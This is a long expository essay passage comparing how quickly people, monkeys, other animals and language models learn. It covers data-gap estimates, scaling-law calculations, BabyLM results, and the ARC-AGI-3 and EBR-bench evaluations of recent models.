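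| Task | People | Other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Find a new card-sorting rule (strict standard) | 6.5 trials | Macaques: 27.8 trials |
| Pick the odd one out, 90% correct | Ages 3 to 5: 203 trials; age 6: 96 trials | Chimpanzees: 2,208 trials; monkeys: 3,508 trials |
| Tell sequences apart, 90% correct | 30 trials | Macaques: 400 trials |

The children aged three to five learned to find the odd one out about eleven times as fast as the chimpanzees, and the six-year-olds learned 23 times as fast. The children and animals were tested in separate experiments, so the exact ratios may partly reflect differences in procedure, but it is hard to attribute the children's advantage to procedure alone. Three-year-olds have had little schooling, so formal education is unlikely to explain the whole gap. They do have language, and children learn the odd-one-out rule even faster when an adult explains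 it.

With more complicated sequences, too, people and monkeys differ mainly in how fast they learn. In *Production of Supra-regular Spatial Sequences by Macaque Monkeys*, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2018) trained macaques to watch a series of locations and then reproduce it in the same order or in mirror order (A-B-C becomes C-B-A), which requires keeping the whole series in memory. The macaques learned the mirror rule and applied it to new series, although some theorists had thought that only people could learn rules of this type, which also occur in language. Preschool children learned the rule much faster, by grouping the locations into chunks. The researchers concluded that speed and strategy may be what is unique to people. *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar* (2020) extends the finding to baboons and also notes that people learn much faster.

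Mills, Coates and colleagues (2024) found a sharper difference between people and monkeys. Adults and children quickly learned many kinds of structured sequence, but monkeys learned only the simplest, such as straight lines. The model that best fitted the adults built short programs to explain the sequences, much like the drawing programs that BPL finds for letters. The model that best fitted the monkeys simply continued the existing pattern. If this is right, monkeys may be slow on complex sequences partly because they don't consider the correct rule.

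Learned rules can also make people less flexible. Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (2019), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, taught 60 people, 22 capuchins and 7 macaques to select three icons in a fixed order. Later, they could all go straight to the last icon. The monkeys used this shortcut more readily, while people tended to stick to the rule.

### When animals learn at once

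Many animals avoid a food after it has made them badly sick once. Rats and mice learn to fear a sound after hearing it once with an electric shock. Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, compares such cases with slower learning by estimating how much information the animal has gained. If a task has *m* situations, each with one right action out of *n*, its complexity in bits is:

$$C=m\log_2 n$$

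One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning whether to freeze at a particular sound takes one bit. Matching two signals to two responses takes two bits, and finding one card-sorting rule out of twelve takes about 3.6 bits.

In one of Meister's examples, mice explored a labyrinth of branching corridors with 64 end points, only one of which had a reward. Matthew Rosenberg, Meister and colleagues reported the experiment in 2021. The shortest route involves one choice between two directions and then five choices among three, since the mouse can also turn back. This gives:

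$$\log_2 2+5\log_2 3\approx 8.9\text{ bits}$$

The mice learned the route after about ten rewards, a rate of roughly 0.9 bits per reward. Cats learn to escape from a locked box at a similar rate, picking out one useful action among hundreds after 5 to 20 successes.

The same species can be extremely slow. In a common laboratory task, a mouse must turn a small wheel left or right depending on which side of a screen a pattern appears. After about 10,000 trials it is right 85% of the time. For two signals and two responses, an animal that is correct with probability *p* has learned:

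$$L=2\,[1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)]$$

At 85%, this comes to 0.78 bits, or less than 0.0001 bits per trial. The mouse in the labyrinth learned more than 10,000 times as much per reward as the mouse at the wheel learned per trial.

On this scale, people in the card-sorting task gained about 0.55 bits per trial and the macaques about 0.13, both under the strict standard. A child who learns to match an animal's name to its picture in an alphabet book gains 4.7 bits, usually over a few exposures. The mouse in the labyrinth therefore compares well with people. But Meister counts only the rewards there, and a mouse can explore a great deal between rewards. Like action efficiency in games, the measure also doesn't account for the abilities and knowledge the animal already had. It measures how well a learner is suited to a problem, not how well it learns in general.

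Some dogs learn names in a way that resembles children's fast mapping. In *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog* (2004), Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer tested Rico, a border collie who knew the names of about 200 objects. They put a new toy among familiar ones and asked for it by a name Rico had never heard. He fetched the new toy in 7 of 10 attempts, apparently because the other toys already had names. Four weeks later, he picked out the right toy in 3 of 6 attempts. Critics pointed out that a dog might prefer new toys, which would explain the first result without word learning. Even if Rico did learn the new names, he relied on the many names he already knew to work them out, much as the children who heard "chromium" used the colour words they knew.

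Meister's explanation for fast and slow learning is partly Bayesian. A mouse has good reason to expect that places lead to food, but none to expect that a pattern on a screen has anything to do with a wheel. Meister suggests that if the animal initially considers a connection 1,000 times less plausible, it should require 1,000 times stronger evidence. This alone doesn't explain why learning takes thousands of trials, because evidence multiplies from trial to trial, as it did in the number game. If each trial favoured the right rule by only two to one, ten trials would overcome odds of 1,000 to one. The evidence from each trial must therefore be very weak for the mouse, or the mouse must use it badly. Meister suggests that accidental coincidences, such as an itch on the side where water appeared, may compete with the real rule. The brain may also first have to develop cells that respond selectively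 to the unfamiliar events, which is slow.

People can avoid part of this problem by talking. If a teacher explains a card game, the players know its rules before the first hand, whereas monkeys would take months to learn them. But nobody explained the rules to the second group of card sorters, and they still tried the right kind of rule almost immediately. This suggests that people expect arbitrary rules in a way that other animals don't, whether because of their upbringing, language or brains.

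### More practice or more capacity?

Monkeys and people may be at different points on the same learning path. *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks* (Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski, 2023) examines this possibility using memory tasks that other researchers had given to both species. In one task, the player sees a series of four pictures and indicates whether the last is the same as the first. Sometimes the last picture instead repeats one from the middle, and the player may wrongly report a match. Monkeys made this mistake more often when the repeated picture was second in the series than when it was third, while its position made little difference for people.

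The researchers trained networks of 5 to 500 units on the same tasks for up to 50,000 trials. On this task, the networks first responded at random, then made errors like the monkeys', and finally performed like people. The training did not reward the monkey-like errors. One learning process produced both patterns, so different behaviour need not mean a different kind of mind. However, on some of the other tasks the networks went from random to human-like responses without a monkey-like stage.

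The study doesn't establish why monkeys would be at an earlier point. Smaller networks generally needed more training to reach the same level, so a monkey-like network could be small or just undertrained. The macaques' performance on card sorting levelled off, which is evidence against a simple lack of practice, but a different kind of training or an earlier start might still have improved it.

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that an inherited increase in information capacity is enough to explain human uniqueness, without special adaptations for language, social reasoning or tools. They define information capacity as how much information a brain can store and pass between its systems, such as memory, attention and learning, in a given time. Their theory predicts that other animals will have some success at abilities thought to be uniquely human, that people will be measurably better at basic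 learning and memory, and that small increases in capacity can produce abilities that look entirely new.

The third prediction depends on how much of a pattern a learner can hold in memory. Someone who can hold only three items of the sequence A-B-A-B sees A-B-A, which doesn't show that "A-B" repeats. To test the idea, Cantlon and Piantadosi used a program that looks for the shortest rule behind a sequence. Until its memory held about four or five items, it found no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so it could only memorise the sequence. Beyond that point, it could find rules and extend them to new cases. A modest difference in memory could therefore determine whether a learner sees the rule or has to learn every case, which would greatly affect how many examples it needs.

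The results for mirror sequences fit the first prediction, and those for finding the odd one out fit the second. People also memorize pictures faster than baboons do. People can learn more than 2,500 in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. But the gap between people and other animals is not always large. After a year of practice, chimpanzees recalled the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people, although with six numerals the chimpanzees scored 65% and people 80%.

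This account also competes with the prefrontal hypothesis. Cantlon and Piantadosi treat cognitive control as one of several abilities that grow with general capacity. They point out that flexible behaviour also improves in species with large brains but relatively small prefrontal cortices, and that the human prefrontal cortex seems to be about as large as expected for a primate brain of human size. If they are right, cognitive control contributes to fast learning but is not the special source of the human advantage.

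The card-sorting results don't fit a simple version of this view well. If the macaques' main problem had been too little memory, they should not have done worse than a player that remembers only one feature. They needed to respond to errors more reliably and to keep following a rule once they had found it. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that limited capacity causes these lapses too, since their definition of capacity covers attention and control as well as storage. But a definition that broad makes the view hard to test. If the only evidence of an animal's capacity is how fast it learns, capacity can't explain that speed. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that capacity is difficult to measure directly, and they call for experiments that test whether it causes the differences between species.

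## How much more training data do machines need than people?

People learn arbitrary rules several times faster than monkeys do, but the gap between people and language models is far wider when measured by all the language each has taken in. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over eighteen years of sixteen-hour days, that is about 210 million words, which Patel rounds to 200 million. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. The million-fold gap that Patel mentions would require about 200 trillion.

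Researchers who study children's language arrive at similar numbers. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that the models get 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for early childhood and often 1 to 10 trillion for large models.

The ratio of a model's training data to a person's doesn't show how much text the model would need just to use language as well as an ordinary person. Leading models are also trained on text about law, chemistry and medicine in dozens of languages, and no adult knows all of that. To estimate the amount more closely, researchers train models on about as many words as a child hears.

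### Models trained on a child's share of words

By age five, children process grammar much as adults do, after hearing about 50 million words, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests what models can learn from a similar amount. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The current edition keeps these limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

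The usual grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. Individual adults choose correctly almost 90% of the time, and their pooled answers are right 96% of the time. Bazin and colleagues report that the best small model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models in the competition did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on trillions more words.

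Other abilities lag much further behind. On constructions that linguists consider especially hard to learn from examples, a model with the older GPT-2 design scored 65% after training on 10 million words (guessing would score 50%). It was barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on more text did not help. Models trained on 100 million words are also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. Progress has also been uneven. In the 100-million-word track in 2025, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 reached by the previous year's winning design.

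The organisers had hoped to test some skills by putting examples in the prompt, but the models had been trained on too little text to learn reliably in context. Charpentier and colleagues cite work by Catherine Olsson and others, in which the parts of a network needed for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is 12 to 25 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood, yet three-year-olds can learn something about a word from hearing it once. With present methods, a language model apparently needs more text than a person encounters in a lifetime before it becomes a good few-shot learner.

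GPT-BERT's training text was also unlike a child's. About a tenth of it was speech to or by children, and a larger language model had written roughly a third. Feng and colleagues used more realistic material, from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. After training on all 2.8 million tokens of transcripts, GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time on a test with simple vocabulary. On two tests of meaning and everyday knowledge, it scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The transcripts cover only a fraction of what children hear, so a complete record might teach a model more, but Michael Frank doubts that it would be enough. Toddlers begin to produce clear sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but GPT-2 trained on 30 million is "a nonsense generator", he told *MIT Technology Review* (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better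 at Learning Than AI Models*).

Besides the number of training words, the similarity between the training text and the test can affect how efficient a model looks. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained 144 small models on samples of 100,000 words, each from one of 16 children's homes. Every child's models predicted speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes, and most of the difference came from words missing from the training sample. A simple program that counts sequences of up to five words reproduced much of the pattern. When samples of the same size were drawn from more homes, the models became better at predicting speech from all the homes together, but their grammar did not clearly improve.

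Bazin and colleagues describe a comparison in which GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it had trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on as many words of Wikipedia. If adults simplify their speech to children in a way that makes it easier to learn from, the benefit doesn't carry over to these models. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in different ways, or that children use something that transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking.

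Deliberate planning probably doesn't explain this part of the human advantage, because toddlers plan poorly yet learn a language from 10 to 30 million words. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on differences between brains and artificial networks, observes that children seem to explore a new game or computer largely at random, and that an adult who thought carefully would learn it much faster.

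### Sight, sound and touch

Transcripts also leave out everything a child sees and touches. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* emphasises that children explore their surroundings actively and get matching signals from several senses at once. When someone says "ball" and rolls one across the floor, the child needs far fewer sentences to work out what the word means. Some evidence suggests that machines can use such signals too. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes an earlier model that learned to match words to objects from one child's head-camera video and transcribed speech, and applied the words to new examples. But unlike a child, who lives through each day once, that model went through the recordings repeatedly in shuffled order.

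Patel estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, including sensory experience. If the total is between 10 and 100 billion, a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens has still received 100 to 10,000 times as much data.

Counting sensory data can reverse the gap. One side in an online debate in June 2026 argued that most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons, and estimated sensory data from the capacity of the eye. One retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, and the second eye adds perhaps only a fifth more because both eyes see nearly the same scene. In 200 million waking seconds, a twelve-year-old has received about 2.4 quadrillion bits. Forty trillion tokens of text compress to about 160 trillion bits, so by this measure the child has received fifteen times as much data as the model.

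Much of what the eye sends to the brain is repetitive. Someone who looks at the same wall for an hour receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that a few hundred or a few thousand tokens are usually enough to represent an image, and that adding images to a model's training has not greatly changed how much data it needs. Leading models also train on pictures, so the comparison should count those as part of the machine's data.

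Patel and Steven Byrnes both point to people who are blind or deaf. If large amounts of visual data made people intelligent, people blind from birth would be far less capable in general, and they are not. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading may take in well under 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence. Patel cites no studies for this. The argument is strong against any theory in which the quantity of sensory data matters most. It is weaker against the idea that children need some experience of the world besides language, because a blind child still hears, touches objects and acts on them, and a deaf child sees.

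Children may also save data by choosing what to learn about. In theory, a learner that asks the right questions can need far fewer examples than one that doesn't choose its examples. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that children don't seem to choose especially well, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times. In 2025, BabyLM tested a related idea by having small models write stories and learn from a larger model's scores. This worked less well than training on ordinary text. But a model that scores stories is a poor substitute for a parent, so the result is weak evidence about how conversation helps children learn.

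### Evolution as pretraining

Another objection is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has already pretrained them. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the result. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible, so it can store at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 5 terabytes, more than 6,000 times as much. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Even if the whole genome were used to set their strengths, there would be less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each.

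The genome is too small to contain anything like a trained model's weights. It can still contain good priors, because a short rule can shape a huge number of connections, as Zador's argument about compressed wiring suggests. Patel accepts this and thinks evolution mainly found good settings and objectives for the learning process. A drive to attend to faces and voices, for example, would take little genetic information and could make a lot of later experience more useful. The genome's size therefore doesn't rule out an inherited way of learning that saves most of the data.

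Inherited knowledge also can't explain why models need so much data for skills they acquire after pretraining. Patel describes companies that hire specialists to demonstrate specific tasks, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. A single skill can require hundreds of experts to write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes, whereas an educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, it may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

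Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives similar examples, including reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. It adds that current AI learned about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, far more than a capable engineer would need.

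These costs are hard to convert into a ratio because companies pay for reliable performance across thousands of variations of a task, not for a first competent attempt. A trained model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. It is more expensive to train a lasting, dependable skill into the model's weights, whereas people seem to acquire such skills with much less practice.

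Driving shows the same difficulty. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel claims that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much experience, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier life. Tesla's supervised system has covered about 10 billion miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or roughly 3,600 times a sixteen-year-old's waking life. Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads come to only about 70 times that waking life, although the company also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both companies' software must run on a computer that fits in the car, which limits the size of the network. A smaller network may need more data to drive equally well, so hardware may explain part of the gap.

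### Would a larger model need less data?

People may need less data than machines simply because their brains are bigger. Larger language models learn more from each token, and Patel roughly estimates that the leading models have 5 trillion parameters. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, so if synapses are comparable to parameters, it is about twenty times larger than those models.

A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 makes it possible to check. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text:

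$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. The researchers estimated *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* by training several hundred models of different sizes.

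The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. A compute-optimal model divides its budget between size and data so as to make the loss as low as possible. At that point, exchanging 1% of the data for 1% more parameters neither helps nor hurts, which means that:

$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}}=\frac{bB}{D^{b}}$$

The penalty for limited size is therefore *b/a* times the penalty for limited data. Now suppose the model has unlimited parameters. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow by the same amount without making the overall loss any worse. If *D′* is the smaller amount of data that the model now needs, then:

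$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}}=\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

With the original estimates, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, the limit on the data saving is a factor of 8.5. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and obtained values of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the limit to about 7. Patel puts it at roughly ten. A model only twenty times larger, like the brain in this comparison, would reduce the data needed by a factor of about four.

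The limit is higher for models that are not compute-optimal. Developers often train small models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run. If such a model has 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, unlimited parameters would cut its data needs by a factor of about 160 to 200, which is still far below 50,000.

Patel infers that people must be on a different scaling curve altogether. The calculation supports a narrower conclusion, that nobody can close the gap just by enlarging models of the present kind and training them in the present way. It can't show where the brain stands, for several reasons:

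- The formula describes transformers trained on text, mostly in a single pass. Whether brains follow a law of the same form is unknown.
- Loss is a poor measure of human ability. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, though people are far better at most practical tasks. A person with 200 million words has not reached a leading model's loss, so the ratio of their data is not the quantity that the formula describes.
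- A synapse may do more or less work than a parameter.

The same essay proposes, while calling the idea "unlikely", that the brain is a vastly oversized network that learns in large, unstable steps from small but varied data. This would lead it to general solutions where a language model would memorise. If so, size would matter much more than the formula implies.

### Missing algorithms or missing computing power?

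The debate of June 2026 was about what the gap implies for future AI. The side that considered the comparisons unfair argued that familiar causes together explain most of the gap. People start with rich priors, as Dubey and colleagues' altered games showed, and AI developers have had little reason to use data sparingly while text was plentiful. Training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on the same total amount of new text. Researchers have also trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training data, then trained a second model on the original and new documents together. This recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that twenty times as much original text would have brought.

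Most such methods save data by using more computation. On this view, AI that learns from as little data as people do will probably need more computing power than today's systems, but not an entirely new kind of algorithm. If so, governments that want to control advanced AI could expect chip controls to keep working.

Byrnes disagrees on both points. He thinks the brain uses a much better algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, and that with it, one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He bases this mainly on an estimate of how much computation the brain does, and less on sample efficiency. Others conclude from the same gap in sample efficiency that human-level AI must be far away, since nobody knows how to close it.

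Byrnes also thinks the count should include repeated and imagined practice. The board-game program AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played all the others in simulation, Byrnes would still want to know about the 40 million. People can rehearse too, but they pay little attention to anything new while replaying a memory, so rehearsal takes time from fresh experience. By this standard, a BabyLM model that reads 100 million words ten times has had a billion words of practice, five times what a person gets by adulthood.

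The inefficiency may matter less commercially than it seems. Patel points out that a company can spread the cost of teaching a model one skill over billions of later uses, whereas every human accountant has to be trained separately. Forethought expects AI systems to become good enough at AI research to find a more efficient learning algorithm themselves. Until then, they may struggle to use the new techniques they invent, because people won't have written much about those techniques for them to learn from.

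Byrnes and his opponent in the June debate made different forecasts, but the opponent accepted that current systems lack some of the ideas needed to learn as people do, especially for building a model of the world that carries over to new situations. They still disagreed about Byrnes's claim that no existing algorithm could learn to drive as a teenager does. His opponent gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model of its environment, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. That would still be far more than a teenager's thirty hours of practice.

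## How quickly do trained machines learn a new task?

A model trained on far more text than any person has read may still learn a new task quickly after training. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of games without instructions, tests this directly. In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By September, one model was completing almost every level, usually in fewer moves than people needed.

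### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 contains 135 games. Each appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nothing happens until the player moves, so fast reflexes don't help. People and models are both told which controls are available and that they should try to win, but they have to discover what counts as winning.

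The games described in *ARC-AGI-3* rely only on basic expectations about objects, geometry, physics and creatures that pursue goals. They avoid letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". As in Dubey and colleagues' altered platform games, adults can't use much of the knowledge they would normally bring to a new game. Models should also be unable to use some of what they have learned from the internet. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player the basics, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

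The foundation tested the games on 458 members of the public in San Francisco, paying them for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It therefore describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, even though most people may fail a given game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All 10 players of one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The other 110 games, which the foundation keeps private for testing models, are harder.

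A model earns a score for each level it completes. If the human baseline for the level is *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the score is:

$$S=\left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

Squaring the ratio penalizes wasted moves heavily. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25% for the level. If it took 100, the formula would give it 1%, but official tests stop the model at five times the baseline, so a completed level always scores at least 4%. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for poor play on the others.

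Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as people on the fourth and never completes the fifth. Its score for the game is:

$$\frac{1(1)+2(1)+3(1)+4(0.25)+5(0)}{1+2+3+4+5}=\frac{7}{15}\approx 47\%$$

The overall result is the average over all the games.

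The foundation later changed the human baseline, *h*. At first, it was the number of actions taken by the second-best player on each level. But on at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest route before the player could know it, so luck had too much influence. The baseline is now the median number of actions among players who completed the level. This change, together with a higher limit on the score for each level, raised scores by only about half a percentage point. However, a model now has to beat only the median player, rather than one of the best, to count as "better than people".

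### From below 1% to 99.9%

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the private games used to test commercial models, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that completed only the easy first level of every game, as efficiently as people, would score 6.7% if each game had five levels and 1.8% if each had ten. The March models must therefore have failed many of the first levels or used far more moves on them than people did.

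The models could read the screen well enough. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when it used extra software with a hand-written strategy. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the same software. The foundation concluded that the models could play such games when someone supplied the right approach, but that an approach written for some games did not carry over to others.

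By July, the best score on the private games was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. That month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) described their software, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema had a model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and plan its moves by running the program. With Schema, and no change to the models' weights, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, and a combination of two Claude models reached 99%.

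These scores are somewhat inflated because when a game went badly, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, most of Sol's shortfall on the public games seems to have come from how it organised its observations. Schema improved memory, modelling and planning at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did not need this kind of software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on the private games through two interfaces. Under the standard interface, the model could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other interface also preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and compressed the history when it grew too long, a process called compaction. ARC Prize repeated both tests at different levels of reasoning effort.

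| Reasoning setting | Score with notes only | Cost | Score with state preserved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With its state preserved and at the maximum setting, Astra beat the median person on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep playing more efficiently than machines, even in games that machines could finish. It found instead that leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people.

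These figures understate Astra's lead in one way, because the human baseline excludes everyone who failed a level. Most human attempts at even the easier public games were not completed, while a model can score 99.9% only by completing nearly everything. But the figures may also overstate the lead, because participants were paid for finishing games, not for using fewer moves, and had about nine games to get through in 90 minutes. They might reasonably have pressed keys to see what happened instead of stopping to think, which would make people look less efficient than they could be.

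### Memory and notes

Astra had the same weights and played the same games under both interfaces, so the large gap between the two sets of scores shows how much fast learning can depend on memory. Under the standard interface, Astra was like a player who forgets everything after each move except what is written on a notepad, and it had to guess which details would matter later. On the games it solved under both interfaces, Astra finished 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens when it kept its state, probably because it did not have to work out the same things again.

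Raising the reasoning setting from low to maximum added 45 percentage points to the score when the model had only notes, but less than one point when its state was preserved. In the second case, however, there was little room left for improvement.

The most surprising result is in the row for no reasoning, where the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If the model really did no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve, so much of the benefit must have come from keeping a record of the game itself, such as earlier screens and moves. This fits only loosely with the part of the prefrontal hypothesis that emphasises holding information in mind. Human working memory holds a few items, whereas Astra could draw on a long and detailed history, which in people would also involve long-term memory.

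People keep their memories between moves, so the second interface matches human conditions more closely. The foundation still reports both results. It argues that the standard interface lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms, and that a truly general AI should manage with it.

Astra recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which steps remained, in a shorthand that it made up for each game. In a game with mechanisms that change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. In another game, a single line gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, which way the player was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and information-dense.

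When the foundation also let Astra write and run code, the model built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program that found routes, then added the rules for combat, a model of how the patrols moved and a program that checked its predictions against the screen. The human participants had neither code nor a notepad, so this result reflects Astra and its tools together. The notes and programs are good evidence that Astra represents a game's rules and uses them to plan, but they do not prove that it could not have learned the games another way.

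### Learning through practice

ARC-AGI-3 measures performance on a first encounter, but much of what people learn takes repeated practice. The research organisation Epoch AI tests how well models learn through practice with EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. The game consists almost entirely of cards, so a model doesn't need strong visual skills to play it well. The test covers the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and the player can achieve up to 21 objectives.

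A model normally plays ten times, and only the last two attempts count. It is told that the first eight are for exploring. It has the rulebook, a way to look up cards and a map, and it can keep notes, but it has to discover the scored objectives itself.

When the benchmark appeared in July 2026, none of the leading models improved with practice. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made up to 30 attempts, and their scores stayed roughly flat and far below an experienced human player's score of 20 objectives. Their first attempts were probably better than those of many beginners.

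One reason was that the models handled fatigue poorly. When a player becomes tired, cards move out of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so losing cards takes away both time and resources. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than 8 rounds. Even random play, which lost 3.5 cards a round, got more than 5 rounds. The models often pursued objectives and ignored the animals and obstacles that were causing the fatigue.

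The models also explored too little. The player builds a deck before each attempt, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but the models kept choosing the same few. When Epoch gave them an experienced player's strategy guide, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they struggled to follow a good strategy as well as to find one. A later guide with more specific steps helped more.

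Poor notes added to the difficulty. Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the test, found that models didn't correct contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it considers looking after one's own notes part of the ability it wants to measure. The results also depended on when the software compressed the history. When this happened earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. A test can therefore underestimate a model's ability to learn if the memory settings don't suit that model.

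Yingying Guo and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI agents in a study of three competitive games. Over 709 games, 32 students mostly shifted from moves that brought the biggest immediate gain to moves that took account of later play, and 29 of them improved on the researchers' measure for their game (Fukai 2026, *Guo ら*). Four kinds of AI agent designed to improve themselves made only brief gains. The researchers concluded that the agents reflected on their games but could not turn those reflections into lasting changes in how they played.

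### How the models caught up

Epoch recruited 15 players from its researchers' personal and professional networks to find out how much people improve. Two dropped out early. The players had the same information as the models and a text-based version of the same game, which they could play up to ten times for a maximum of 60 hours. They earned $30 an hour, plus a bonus for high scores. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

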